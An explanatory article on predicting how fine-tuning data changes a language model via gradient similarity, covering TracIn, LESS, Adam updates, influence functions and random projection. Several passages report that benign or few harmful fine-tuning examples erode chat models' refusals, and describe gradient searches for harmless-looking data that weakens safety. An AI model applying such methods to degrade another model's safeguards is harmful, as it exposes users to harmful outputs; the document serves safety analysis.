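# Predicting the effects of fine-tuning from gradient similarity

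## What does it mean to forecast fine-tuning from gradients?

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller dataset. Companies and researchers use it to fit a general model to a particular job, such as summarising clinical notes or answering questions about a product. They would like to know before training how the dataset will change the model. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long et al., 2026) describes a healthcare provider that fine-tunes a model on clinical data. A failed run may use hundreds of hours of graphics processor time and leave the provider with a worse model than it started with.

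Forecasts are also useful because fine-tuning can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, Meta's Llama-2 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, on ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly. Afterwards the models complied more often with harmful requests. Openly harmful training data had a larger effect, and ten harmful examples were enough to break GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards. But nobody had put anything malicious into the ordinary datasets, and a person screening them for harmful content would have found little to object to.

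Gradient-based forecasting predicts the effects of fine-tuning from how training examples would change the model's weights, rather than from their text. One computes a gradient for each example in the candidate data (the examples being considered for training) to find which way training on it would push the weights. One does the same for a target set, a small number of examples that represent the behaviour in question, such as solved algebra problems or answers to harmful requests. Where the two pushes agree, training on the candidate should strengthen the behaviour. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) justifies this approach on the grounds that a content filter classifies an example by what it looks like, whereas the gradient describes the update that training on it would cause.

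### Loss, gradient and step

A language model takes some text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are adjustable numbers, often billions of them. A typical fine-tuning example pairs an instruction with a completion, the answer the model should learn to give. The loss on the example measures how badly the model predicts the completion. It is the average, over the tokens in the completion, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave each token. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives every correct token a probability of one half, and zero if it gives every correct token a probability of one.

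Change one weight by a tiny amount and the loss changes by a tiny amount. The ratio of the two is the derivative of the loss with respect to that weight, and the per-example gradient is the list of these derivatives, one for each weight. Moving the weights along the gradient raises the loss fastest, so training moves them the opposite way:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

The step size, or learning rate, η (eta) is a small positive number. Fine-tuning consists of many such steps, each usually using the average gradient over a batch of examples. In the notation of Qi and colleagues, the goal is to find the change Δθ in the weights θ that minimises the sum of −log p(answer | prompt; θ + Δθ) over the dataset. Most practitioners use Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's step based on its past gradients, but the theory starts from plain gradient steps.

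A gradient with billions of entries is awkward to handle, but many fine-tuning runs leave most of the weights unchanged. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a method that freezes the original weights and trains only pairs of small matrices. Each pair's product adds a correction to one of the model's large matrices. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has nearly 17 million entries, while a pair of matrices with 4,096 × 8 entries each has about 66,000 in total. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA can cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000, and the gradient shrinks with it. For Llama-2-7B, which has about seven billion weights, *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) computed LoRA gradients less than 2% the size of the model.

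### The one-step formula

Forecasting fine-tuning from gradients means predicting how a gradient step on a training example z will change a model's loss on an example z′ from the target set. If the model has weights θ and the gradient of its loss on z is ∇ℓ(z), the step changes θ by −η∇ℓ(z), where η is the learning rate.

For a small enough move, a smooth function changes in proportion to the move; this is the first-order Taylor expansion. With many weights the proportionality takes the form of an inner product: for each weight, multiply the derivative by the distance moved, then add everything up. So

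change in ℓ(z′) ≈ ⟨∇ℓ(z′), movement of the weights⟩ = −η ⟨∇ℓ(z′), ∇ℓ(z)⟩

Everything on the right-hand side is available before the step. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, used this estimate to trace a finished model's predictions back to the training examples that influenced them. Xia and colleagues then used it to choose training data, and He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, used it to search for examples that look harmless but weaken a model's safety.

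If the inner product of the loss gradients on z and z′ is positive, the gradients point broadly the same way and a training step on z lowers the loss on z′. If it is negative, the step raises that loss. If it is close to zero, the step has little effect on that loss, at least to a first approximation. Gradient similarity means either this inner product or the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The cosine ignores the gradients' lengths, which makes examples easier to compare but discards the size of the effect. An influence score is any gradient-based estimate of how training on one example changes the loss on another.

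Because the inner product is linear, the forecast for a batch is the average of the forecasts for its members, so one can score each candidate separately without testing combinations. The inner product is also symmetric, so for equal step sizes, training on z should help z′ exactly as much as training on z′ helps z. The effects of real training soon depart from both patterns, because each step changes the gradients used in the next.

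The forecast can be calculated by hand for a model with two weights. Let f(x) = a·b·x with a = b = 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. The training example is x = 1, y = 2 and the target example is x = 2, y = 4, so the model fits both when a·b = 2. On the training example, the output is 1 too low. The derivative of the loss with respect to a is (output − y)·b·x = −1, and the derivative with respect to b is the same, so the gradient is (−1, −1). On the target example, the output is 2 too low and x is 2, so the gradient is (−4, −4). The inner product of the two gradients is 4 + 4 = 8, so one gradient descent step on the training example with a learning rate of 0.01 should change the target loss by about −0.08.

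The step changes both weights to 1.01, which raises the output on the target example to 2.0402 and lowers the loss from 2 to 1.9204, a change of −0.0796. The table shows the same calculation for a step of 0.1 and for two other training examples, one that the model already gets right and one that moves the weights in the opposite direction.

| Training example | Gradient | Forecast, step 0.01 | Actual | Forecast, step 0.1 | Actual |
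|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, y = 2 | (−1, −1) | −0.08 | −0.0796 | −0.80 | −0.752 |
| x = 1, y = 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x = 1, y = 0 | (1, 1) | +0.08 | +0.0804 | +0.80 | +0.832 |

For the first training example, a step ten times larger increases the forecast error more than a hundredfold, from 0.0004 to 0.048, because the main term the formula leaves out grows with the square of the step size. The error rises from about 0.5% to about 6% of the actual change.

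Pruthi and colleagues ran the same check on a real network, one with 240,000 weights that recognises handwritten digits, by measuring the loss just before and just after a step. Across 100 random test images, the forecast and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.978. This is good but limited evidence for the formula. The gradients came from the same steps they were used to forecast, whereas someone forecasting a whole run has only the gradients from before it. A correlation can also be high even if every forecast is too large by the same factor.

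### The kernel and the lazy regime

How long those early gradients stay useful depends on how much they change during training. Theorists studied this question before anyone asked it about chat models.

By the chain rule, a loss gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the model's output, multiplied by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In the two-weight model, the first factor is the error, which is −1 on the training example and −2 on the target. The second is the gradient of f, (b·x, a·x), which starts at (1, 1) for the training example and (2, 2) for the target. The inner product of these output gradients is 4, and multiplying it by the two errors gives 8, the inner product of the loss gradients.

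The neural tangent kernel is the matrix of this second kind of inner product for every pair of inputs. (A kernel is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. A language model outputs a score for every possible token, so each entry of its kernel is itself a matrix.) *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced it and showed that it determines how a model's outputs change during gradient descent. At each moment, the model's error on one training input changes its output on every other input, in proportion to the kernel entry that connects them. If the kernel stayed constant, one could calculate the whole course of training in advance. With squared error, for instance, the error would shrink exponentially, and fastest along the directions in which the kernel is largest.

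Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In real networks, it changes during training. For example, the entry of 4 in the two-weight model becomes 4.08 after a step of 0.01 on the first training example, and 4.84 after a step of 0.1.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that infinite width was not really the point. They compared the path of the real model with the path of its linear approximation, the model one gets by keeping the output gradients fixed at their starting values. The two paths are always close at the beginning. Training is lazy when they remain close until it stops, and the lazy regime is the range of conditions under which this happens. For squared error they derived a sufficient condition:

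(distance from the wanted output) × (curvature) ÷ (slope)² is much less than 1

The slope is the size of the output gradient, and the curvature is how fast that gradient changes as the weights move. For the two-weight model and its first training example, the value is 1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.5, which is not small. Fitting that example completely moves both weights from 1 to 1.41 and doubles the kernel. If the same model instead starts at a = b = 10 and is trained to output 101 at x = 1, the error is still 1, but the squared slope is 200, so the value is 0.005. The weights only have to reach 10.05, and the kernel grows by 1%, so a forecast made at the start of that run would still be nearly right at the end.

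Fine-tuning is somewhat like this, because pretraining already brings the model close to solving many tasks. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2023) gives two conditions for training to follow the kernel computed at the pretrained weights. The first is linearisation, meaning that each step changes the output by about as much as the current gradients imply. The second is fixed features, meaning that those gradients stay about the same as they were before training. The digit-recognition check tests only something like linearisation, but a forecast made before training also needs fixed features. In the paper's experiments on 14 language tasks, fine-tuning often behaved this way when the task was phrased as filling in a missing word.

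Chizat and colleagues, however, found that their image-recognition networks performed worse when trained in the lazy regime, and concluded that laziness is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on hard tasks. Their networks did not start from a pretrained language model, so the result may not hold for fine-tuning. Still, it raises the possibility that the runs in which a model learns the most are also the hardest to forecast.

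### From loss to behaviour

Changes in loss matter mainly for what they suggest about behaviour, and the target set provides that link. If training makes the harmful answers in the target set more probable, one expects the model to give harmful answers more often. He et al. build on that intuition, but warn that a lower loss on harmful answers may not mean that the model answers more harmful requests.

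The standard form of that number is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, or declining, as developers train chat models to do. The rate depends heavily on how researchers decide which replies count as answers. He et al. gave each of their models 520 harmful instructions and scored the replies in two ways. First, they searched each reply for stock phrases of refusal and counted it as a success if they found none. Second, they had GPT-3.5 grade each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5 and counted only those graded 5. After fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat had an ASR of 95.3% by the phrase search and 65.8% by the GPT-3.5 grades.

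A gap of nearly 30 points matters more because its size can differ between models. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight evaluators on identical outputs and found that the choice of evaluator and cutoff can change the measured attack success rate, and in one comparison changed which model looked more robust. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains how this can happen with a single judge. It describes two systems that differ only in how accurately the judge scores their outputs. The measured rates average 0.46 for one, which is too low, and 0.6 for the other, which is too high. Anyone who forecasts an attack success rate therefore has to specify the evaluator and cutoff.

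### Ranking examples, ranking datasets, stating a size

Forecasts based on gradients differ in how much they try to predict. The least demanding kind only ranks candidate examples from most to least likely to strengthen a behaviour, so that the top of the list can be kept or discarded. Xia and colleagues keep the top 5% for training. Reddy and colleagues rank examples in order to remove some of them, and say that this doesn't require predicting how much the loss will change. An error that scales every score by the same factor doesn't change the ranking. In the table above, the forecasts for the larger step are off by several percent but still put the three training examples in the right order.

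Ranking whole datasets by how much training on each would strengthen the behaviour is harder than ranking single examples. Examples in a long run are not independent, because once a model has learned from one, it learns little from a near-copy. Averaging the examples' scores, which follows from the one-step formula, counts both in full. *In Good GRACEs* (2025) tested such an average for choosing a teacher, a model whose outputs are used to train another model, the student. The averaged gradient similarity had a low correlation with how well the students performed after training.

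Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) had more success with a different design in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*. They sorted one large pool into ten groups by gradient distance from a target set, then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on 500 examples from each group. The loss on the target set rose steadily with distance. Task scores followed the ordering less reliably, especially with newer models. The subsets were much easier to compare than real datasets because they came from a single pool and were the same size.

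The most ambitious forecast predicts the size of a change, such as a dataset raising the test score by two points or the attack success rate from 5% to 20%. The formula does give a size, such as the −0.08 above, but only in units of loss and only for one step. Converting that into points on a test requires further evidence about how changes in loss relate to changes in behaviour. Luo and colleagues successfully forecast test scores without using gradient similarity. They fitted a predictor to the records of earlier fine-tuning runs, using statistics of each dataset and measurements from a trial run of 100 steps. On 370 held-out runs, its root-mean-square error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of its predictions fell within three points of the true score.

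### Forecast and attribution

A forecast uses only what is known before training, while an attribution explains a finished run. The two are easy to confuse because they use the same arithmetic and produce the same sort of score.

The original method of Pruthi et al. is attribution. It adds up the one-step estimate over the steps at which the run used an example, using the weights at each step, so it can be applied only after the run. Pruthi et al. point out that the version based on saved copies of the model also works for an example that was never in the training set. It then estimates what the example would have done at those points in the old run, which is not a full forecast of a new one. He et al. measure all gradients at the chat model before fine-tuning, so their method is a full forecast.

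The approach of Xia and colleagues falls between these. They wanted gradients from several stages of training, but the later stages depend on which data is selected, and the selection depends on the gradients. They therefore trained briefly on a random 5% of the data and measured gradients at copies of the model saved along the way, known as warmup checkpoints. This requires a short training run but uses nothing from the run it is meant to forecast. *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) makes a similar distinction for predictors in general, between those that use only what is available before fine-tuning and those that also use part of a run.

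In one experiment, Reddy and colleagues took models that others had already fine-tuned on insecure code and collected the harmful answers these models gave to unrelated questions. They then tested whether the gradients of the insecure code were closer to those answers than the gradients of matching secure code were. Because both the weights and the target answers came from finished runs, a positive result can show that training data and behaviour are connected, but not whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour before fine-tuning.

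Hindsight can also enter through the choice of target examples alone. Suppose an investigator measures every gradient on the model before fine-tuning, but picks the target examples because an earlier run went wrong in that way. The formula gives the change in loss on any example z′, but the investigator has to choose z′. The scores are therefore still a forecast in form, though a good part of their accuracy comes from how the targets were chosen.

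## How does a one-step estimate become a score for a whole training run?

Fine-tuning takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and the one-step formula covers only one of them. Adding up the estimates for each step gives a score for the whole run, which is the approach Pruthi and colleagues take in their attribution method, TracIn. They start from an ideal version that needs no gradients and assumes the run trains on one example at a time. After every step, this version measures how much the loss on a target example z′ fell and credits the fall to the training example used in that step. An example's influence is the sum of its credits. Because each step's change is credited to exactly one example, the influences of all the training examples add up to the total fall in loss on z′ over the run.

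Batches spoil this accounting, since there is no obvious way to divide a single change in loss among the members of a batch. The gradient estimate gets round the problem. A batch step follows the average of the members' gradients, so each member's share is its own inner product with the target gradient, times the learning rate and divided by the batch size. But one would still need the weights at every step. Pruthi and colleagues therefore use checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals, and let each one stand for the steps leading up to it:

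TracIn score(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ⟨∇ℓ(z; θᵢ), ∇ℓ(z′; θᵢ)⟩

Here θᵢ is the weights at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate during that part of training. The sum assumes that the run visits each example once between checkpoints, and it ignores the order. Pruthi and colleagues consider ignoring the order an improvement in a sense, because the order would differ in another run.

They tested the score on an image classifier after giving 10% of its training images a wrong label. A mislabelled image should have a large influence on its own loss, because few other examples push the model towards the wrong label. When they ranked the images by this self-influence, the top fifth contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half for two competing methods.

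The choice of checkpoints affects the result. An early checkpoint revealed more mislabelled deer and frogs, and a later one more trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. Checkpoints from after the loss has flattened add little, since the gradients there are tiny. It is less clear how much using more checkpoints helps. *TRAK* (2023), a paper on a different attribution method, found little improvement from sampling more of the training run. Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) argue in *Revisit, Extend, and Enhance Hessian-Free Influence Functions* that summing over checkpoints can even hurt, because if an example helps early and harms later, the two contributions cancel and the example looks irrelevant.

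### A forecast has no run to sum over

TracIn needs checkpoints from the run it explains, but when someone is still choosing the training data, that run can't start yet. LESS, a data-selection method by Xia and colleagues, instead uses checkpoints from the warmup run described earlier. They trained on a random 5% of a pool of about 270,000 instruction examples for four epochs (passes through the data), saving a checkpoint after each epoch. This took roughly 420 steps in total at their batch size of 128. They then scored every candidate in the pool at all four checkpoints, including the 95% not used in the warmup run.

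The substitution assumes that gradients in the warmup run resemble those in the eventual run, at least closely enough to rank the candidates in the same order. The derivation does not establish this, and the scores are useful only to the extent that it holds. Both runs start from the same weights, but they diverge because the warmup run trains on a random sample, while the eventual run trains on data selected for being unlike a random sample.

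### Replacing the gradient with Adam's update

The one-step formula assumes plain gradient descent, and Pruthi and colleagues note that it has to change for other optimisers. Adam works better for language models. When Xia and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on a random quarter of their data, the average score on three benchmarks was 46.9 with Adam and 44.0 with plain gradient descent. The benchmarks were MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects), TyDiQA (questions in many languages about a passage of text) and BBH (hard reasoning tasks).

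Adam keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. If the example z has gradient g at step t, the update Γ(z) comes from

m = (β₁ × old m + (1 − β₁) × g) ÷ (1 − β₁ᵗ)

v = (β₂ × old v + (1 − β₂) × g²) ÷ (1 − β₂ᵗ)

Γ(z) = m ÷ √(v + ε)

with each operation applied to every weight separately. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages forget, the divisions by 1 − βᵗ correct for their starting at zero, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The weights then move by −η Γ(z), so the one-step forecast becomes −η ⟨∇ℓ(z′), Γ(z)⟩. Optimisation researchers call Γ a preconditioned update, because Adam rescales the gradient before taking the step.

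Adam's rescaling can reverse a forecast. Suppose a model has two weights, with gradients usually about 10 in size on the first and about 0.1 on the second. If the target gradient is (1, 2) and the candidate's gradient is (10, −0.1), their inner product is 10 − 0.2 = 9.8, so the candidate should lower the target loss under plain gradient descent. Adam divides each entry of the candidate's gradient by its usual size. If we ignore the running average m, the update is (1, −1). Its inner product with the target gradient is 1 − 2 = −1, so the same candidate should raise the target loss under Adam.

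Adam also removes the symmetry of the one-step formula, because it transforms the candidate's gradient but not the target's. It makes the circularity worse too, since the old values of m and v depend on all the gradients before them. Xia and colleagues take these values from the warmup run. The candidates at a checkpoint therefore share most of m. With the common setting β₁ = 0.9, nine tenths of the weight in that average goes to past examples and one tenth to the candidate's own gradient.

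To test whether the correction helped, Xia and colleagues selected 5% of the pool with each of three versions of the score and trained on each selection. Averaged over the three benchmarks, plain gradients scored 49.7 and Adam updates scored 50.5. A third version used only the sign of each gradient entry, which approximates Adam early in training, and scored 47.8. Random selection scored 46.0. Plain gradients therefore gave most of the gain over random selection, and on TyDiQA they scored slightly higher than Adam updates. The warmup run in this comparison used the whole pool, which should have made Adam's running averages more accurate than a 5% warmup would.

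The complete LESS score for a candidate z is

score(z) = Σᵢ η̄ᵢ × cos(average target gradient at θᵢ, Γ(z; θᵢ))

where i runs over the four warmup checkpoints and η̄ᵢ is the average learning rate in epoch i. The average matters because the learning rate falls during training. With the exact rate at each step, an example could score well merely because it happened to come up early. If the target set has several parts, such as the 57 subjects of MMLU, each part gets its own average gradient and the candidate keeps its best score. In practice the gradients are LoRA gradients, which Xia and colleagues compress further before comparing them.

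### Why LESS uses a cosine

The score contains a cosine where the derivation gives an inner product. The reason is that inner products favour examples with short answers.

Since the loss averages over tokens, an example's gradient is the average of its token gradients. These point in partly different directions, and averaging cancels the differences. Xia and colleagues sketch a simple model in which each token's gradient is a part shared across the answer plus independent noise. If the shared part has length 1 and the noise has an average squared length of 100, a one-token answer has a gradient of length about √(1 + 100), or 10. Averaging over a hundred tokens divides the noise's average squared length by 100, so a hundred-token answer has a gradient of length about √(1 + 100/100), or 1.4. They doubt that the noise in real text is independent, since the tokens of an answer are related, but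 in their datasets longer answers did have shorter gradients.

In this model, the extra length of short answers' gradients is all noise, which is as likely to lower an inner product as to raise it. Short answers are therefore overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. Data selection takes only the top end, so it selects too many short answers whose noise happened to raise their inner products.

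Xia and colleagues compared the two versions on Llama-2-7B, selecting 5% of the pool each time. The table gives the benchmark score and, in brackets, the average length in tokens of the selected examples.

| Benchmark | Random selection | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105) | 47.3 (11) | 50.2 (15) |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 (105) | 52.3 (20) | 56.2 (44) |
| BBH | 38.9 (105) | 37.4 (19) | 41.5 (101) |

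The inner product did worse than random selection on two of the three benchmarks. Switching to the cosine raised the average length of the examples selected for BBH, whose answers include the reasoning, from 19 tokens to 101. The examples selected for MMLU, whose answers are single letters, stayed short.

Normalising also limits the effect of outliers. Pruthi and colleagues found that misclassified training examples had such large gradients that they appeared to strongly influence many unrelated test examples, and filtered those training examples out. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) also discusses outliers whose influence is overestimated because their gradients are large.

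Using cosines discards the size of the effect. In the two-weight model f(x) = a·b·x from the previous section, the target gradient was (−4, −4), and the training example x = 1, y = 2 had gradient (−1, −1). If y is 1.01 instead, the model's prediction is already nearly right, and the gradient is only (−0.01, −0.01). Both examples have a cosine of 1 with the target, so they tie, although a step on the second lowers the target loss only a hundredth as much. Averaging is also a problem. The mean of a batch's inner products with the target equals the inner product of the batch's mean gradient with the target, but the same is generally not true of cosines. A LESS score can therefore rank candidates, but it no longer estimates a change in loss.

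Xia and colleagues do not regard the length bias as a fault in the influence formula, because a short example's gradient is larger and a step along it moves the weights further. They think selecting individual tokens would be the better remedy, since only some of the gradients within an answer help, but they considered this too computationally demanding for large language models.

The cosine also doesn't make scores comparable between targets. In *Improving Influence-based Instruction Tuning Data Selection for Balanced Learning of Diverse Capabilities*, Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) computed LESS scores for seven benchmarks and found that some received much higher scores than others from the same pool. MMLU scored far above BBH, although the pool consisted of reasoning data and was closer to BBH. Because LESS keeps each candidate's highest score across the benchmarks, most of the selected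 examples were chosen for MMLU. To correct this, they subtract the mean from all the scores for each target example and divide by the standard deviation, so that a high score is high relative to other scores for the same target. They suggest that completion length may partly cause the imbalance.

### Influence functions and the inverse Hessian

Many papers use the word influence for a different quantity. Influence functions are a tool from statistics that Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, applied to modern machine learning. They start from a finished model whose weights minimise the average loss on n training examples, and estimate what would happen to the loss on z′ if one removed z and trained to the new minimum:

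change in ℓ(z′) after removing z ≈ (1/n) ⟨∇ℓ(z′), H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z)⟩

The Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero. Removing z leaves an imbalance of ∇ℓ(z)/n, and the weights move until the gradients of the remaining examples have changed enough to cancel it. Those gradients change by H times the movement, so the movement is H⁻¹∇ℓ(z)/n. Koh and Liang describe the inverse Hessian as measuring the "resistance" of the other training points to the removal of z. Where the training loss curves steeply, a small movement is enough to restore the balance, so z has little influence in that direction.

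Gradient similarity leaves this resistance out. How much that matters depends on the length of training, as a quadratic loss shows. Suppose the training loss has curvature h along one weight, and z counts for slightly more than before at every step. After k steps with learning rate η, the extra movement along that weight is proportional to z's gradient there, multiplied by

(1 − (1 − ηh)ᵏ) ÷ h

When ηhk is much less than 1, this value is close to ηk regardless of the curvature, so every weight counts equally, which gives the plain inner product. When ηhk is large, the value is close to 1/h, which gives the influence function.

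For example, suppose the curvature is 100 along the first weight and 1 along the second, and the learning rate is 0.001. The gradient is (1, 1) for z and (2, −1) for the target. The score is then twice the first multiplier, minus the second multiplier, and a positive score means that z lowers the target loss.

| Steps | Multiplier, first weight | Multiplier, second weight | Score of z |
|---|---|---|---|
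| 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | +0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0065 | 0.0100 | +0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.63 | −0.61 |
| No limit | 0.01 | 1 | −0.98 |

The plain inner product is 2 − 1 = 1, so gradient similarity classes z as helpful. This is correct for the first 16 steps. After that, movement along the steep direction has stopped but movement along the shallow one continues, and z becomes harmful. The gradients of z and the target stay constant in this example, so the error comes entirely from changes in the gradients of the rest of the training data.

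A ranking therefore doesn't need the inverse Hessian if the run is short enough given the curvature, or if the curvature is about equal in the directions that separate the candidates. Yang and colleagues point to another case, in which practitioners add a large constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal before inverting it. They add a constant because neural networks often have Hessians with no usable inverse. As λ grows, the inverse approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, and the ranking approaches that of the plain inner product.

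Including the inverse Hessian helped in one experiment and hurt in another. Koh and Liang trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and computed the scores with and without the inverse Hessian. Without it, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every other image harmful, because pixel values are never negative, so the sign of the inner product depends only on the labels. Many images with the same label were actually harmful. Yang and colleagues flipped the labels of some points in two small artificial datasets and tried to find them with both scores. For a linear classifier, the scores agreed almost perfectly. For a small neural network, the inner product alone still separated the flipped points from the normal ones, but the score with the inverse Hessian mixed them together, probably because of errors in approximating the inverse.

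Flipped labels are an easy test, since their gradients point nearly opposite to those of correct examples. Yang and colleagues therefore claim only that the inner product reliably separates helpful examples from harmful ones, not that it recovers the exact influence. They also warn that it can fail on a model far from convergence, whose gradients may be noisy and poor predictors of where training will end up. A forecast made before fine-tuning may have this problem, which is a reason to prefer gradients from a warmup run over those from the untouched model.

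The influence function is not a ready alternative for forecasting, though. It assumes that there is a unique minimum and that the model has reached it. In *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) add that it ignores the optimiser and when an example appeared in training, and that it cannot separate pretraining from fine-tuning. They prefer to start by differentiating through every step of the actual run, which avoids these limitations but requires storing every intermediate set of weights. Their approximation needs only a few checkpoints, six in their experiments, but these come from the run under study, so the method as they use it gives attributions rather than forecasts.

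Using the Hessian also takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues trained 135 million LoRA weights in Llama-2-7B, whose Hessian would have about 18 million billion entries. Koh and Liang avoid writing out the matrix by computing only its products with vectors, but *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) describes even this as hard for large models and notes that most recent work on language models uses gradients alone.

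### When the loss falls and the behaviour stays the same

All these scores concern the loss on the target set, and even a perfect prediction of that loss could be a poor prediction of behaviour. Suppose a model gives the correct letter in a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30 and a wrong letter 0.40, and training raises these to 0.45 and 0.50 while making the other letters less likely. The loss on the correct answer falls from 1.20 to 0.80, but a model that picks the most likely letter still gets the question wrong.

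Longer answers make such mismatches more likely, because the loss is an average over tokens and a few tokens may determine what the model does. For example, suppose a harmful answer of 100 tokens begins with "Sure", and a chat model gives that opening a probability of 0.001. Its loss on the first token is then 6.9. If the loss on the other 99 tokens averages 1.0, the loss on the whole answer is 1.06. Fine-tuning on chemistry texts might lower the average loss on the later tokens to 0.9 by making technical vocabulary more probable. The total falls to 0.96, but the model opens with "Sure" as rarely as before. Another dataset might raise the probability of the opening to one half without changing the loss on the later tokens. The total then falls only to 1.00, so a ranking by target loss puts the chemistry texts first, even though the second dataset makes the model start to comply half the time.

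Real runs show the same gap for accuracy. Xia and colleagues tracked target loss and accuracy while training three models and found that lower loss did not always bring higher accuracy. In the experiment that sorted a pool into ten groups by distance from a target set, Nayak and colleagues also sorted by sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. Among the closest groups, the one picked by LESS gradients gave the lowest target loss after training, but the one picked by embeddings gave better scores on four of the five tasks despite a much higher loss. Dai and colleagues found that LESS selected more examples for MMLU than for any other benchmark, yet the resulting models often scored lower on MMLU than models trained on random data.

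The same estimate works for any quantity that varies smoothly with the weights, not just the loss, if its gradient replaces ∇ℓ(z′). Yang and colleagues did this with a measure of fairness, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups of people. Accuracy and the attack success rate can't be used directly, because they jump when an answer changes from wrong to right or from a refusal to compliance. For the chemistry example, one could use the log-probability of "Sure" minus that of a typical refusal. This would rank the two datasets correctly, provided the investigator already knew which words determine whether the model complies.

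## How can the gradients of a million examples be compared?

*Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) puts the size of one full gradient at about 4.7 GB for a model with 1.2 billion weights, so a million of them would take up 4.7 petabytes. LESS needs gradients for about 270,000 examples at each of four checkpoints, which would take up about 15 petabytes for a model with seven billion weights, at 2 bytes per number.

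A researcher with a single fixed target set can keep its average gradient in memory and save only one inner product per candidate instead of the full gradient. Storing the gradients is useful when the same candidates have to be scored against other targets later. Computation is harder to avoid than storage, because every gradient requires a forward pass through the model to get the loss and a backward pass to get the derivatives. The backward pass usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.

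### LoRA gradients and random projection

LESS first restricts the gradient to the 135 million LoRA weights that Xia and colleagues trained in Llama-2-7B. This reduces the gradients from 15 petabytes to about 290 terabytes.

The restriction discards part of the gradient. If LoRA adds the product BA to a layer's weights, the gradient for B is the layer's full gradient multiplied by the transpose of A, and the gradient for A is the transpose of B multiplied by the full gradient. Any part of the full gradient that becomes zero in both multiplications, given the current A and B, is lost. This matters little if the fine-tuning run also trains LoRA matrices, as it did in these experiments, but matters more if the run trains all the weights.

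Random projection then reduces each gradient from 135 million entries to 8,192. Each new entry is the sum of all the old entries, with a plus or minus sign chosen at random for each, and every gradient gets the same signs. Multiplying the first new entries of two gradients gives a sum of products of their old entries. Products of old entries in the same position add up to the original inner product, because their signs agree. Products of old entries in different positions have random signs and tend to cancel. Averaging the products of all 8,192 pairs of new entries removes most of the remaining noise.

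According to the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem from 1984, a random projection of any finite set of points will very probably keep all the distances between them nearly unchanged if the new dimension is large enough. The required dimension depends on the number of points and the acceptable error, but not on the original dimension.

The error is small relative to the lengths of the gradients, but not necessarily relative to their inner product. With 8,192 dimensions, a cosine is typically off by about 1/√8,192, or 0.011. Two candidates with cosines of 0.20 and 0.10 will stay in order, but two with cosines of 0.015 and 0.010 could easily swap places. With 1,024 dimensions, the typical error is 0.031.

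In practice, smaller projections lowered scores only modestly. Xia and colleagues tested dimensions of 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192, and the average scores on their three benchmarks were 48.4, 48.8, 49.2 and 49.7, compared with 46.0 for random selection. They ran each setting only once, so the differences between successive dimensions may be noise, but even the smallest projection kept about two thirds of the largest one's gain over random selection.

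The reported storage of 17.7 GB matches the calculation (270,000 examples × 4 checkpoints × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes) and fits on a laptop. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 graphics processor, or about six gradients a second. Scoring the candidates against a new target set then took less than a minute. Using one checkpoint instead of four cuts the gradient computation to a quarter, but lowered the average benchmark score from 49.3 to 47.8.

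### SimpleLoRIF

Reddy and colleagues developed SimpleLoRIF to filter Tulu 3, a fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples. SimpleLoRIF simplifies an attribution method that Li, Le and colleagues applied to a model with 70 billion weights and 3.8 million training examples in *LoRIF* (2026).

Both methods use the way a layer's gradient is built. For each token, a layer multiplies a list of inputs x by its weight matrix to produce a list of outputs, and backpropagation computes the derivatives δ of the loss with respect to those outputs. The token's contribution to the gradient is a table of the products of each entry of δ with each entry of x. The layer's gradient is the sum of these tables over all tokens.

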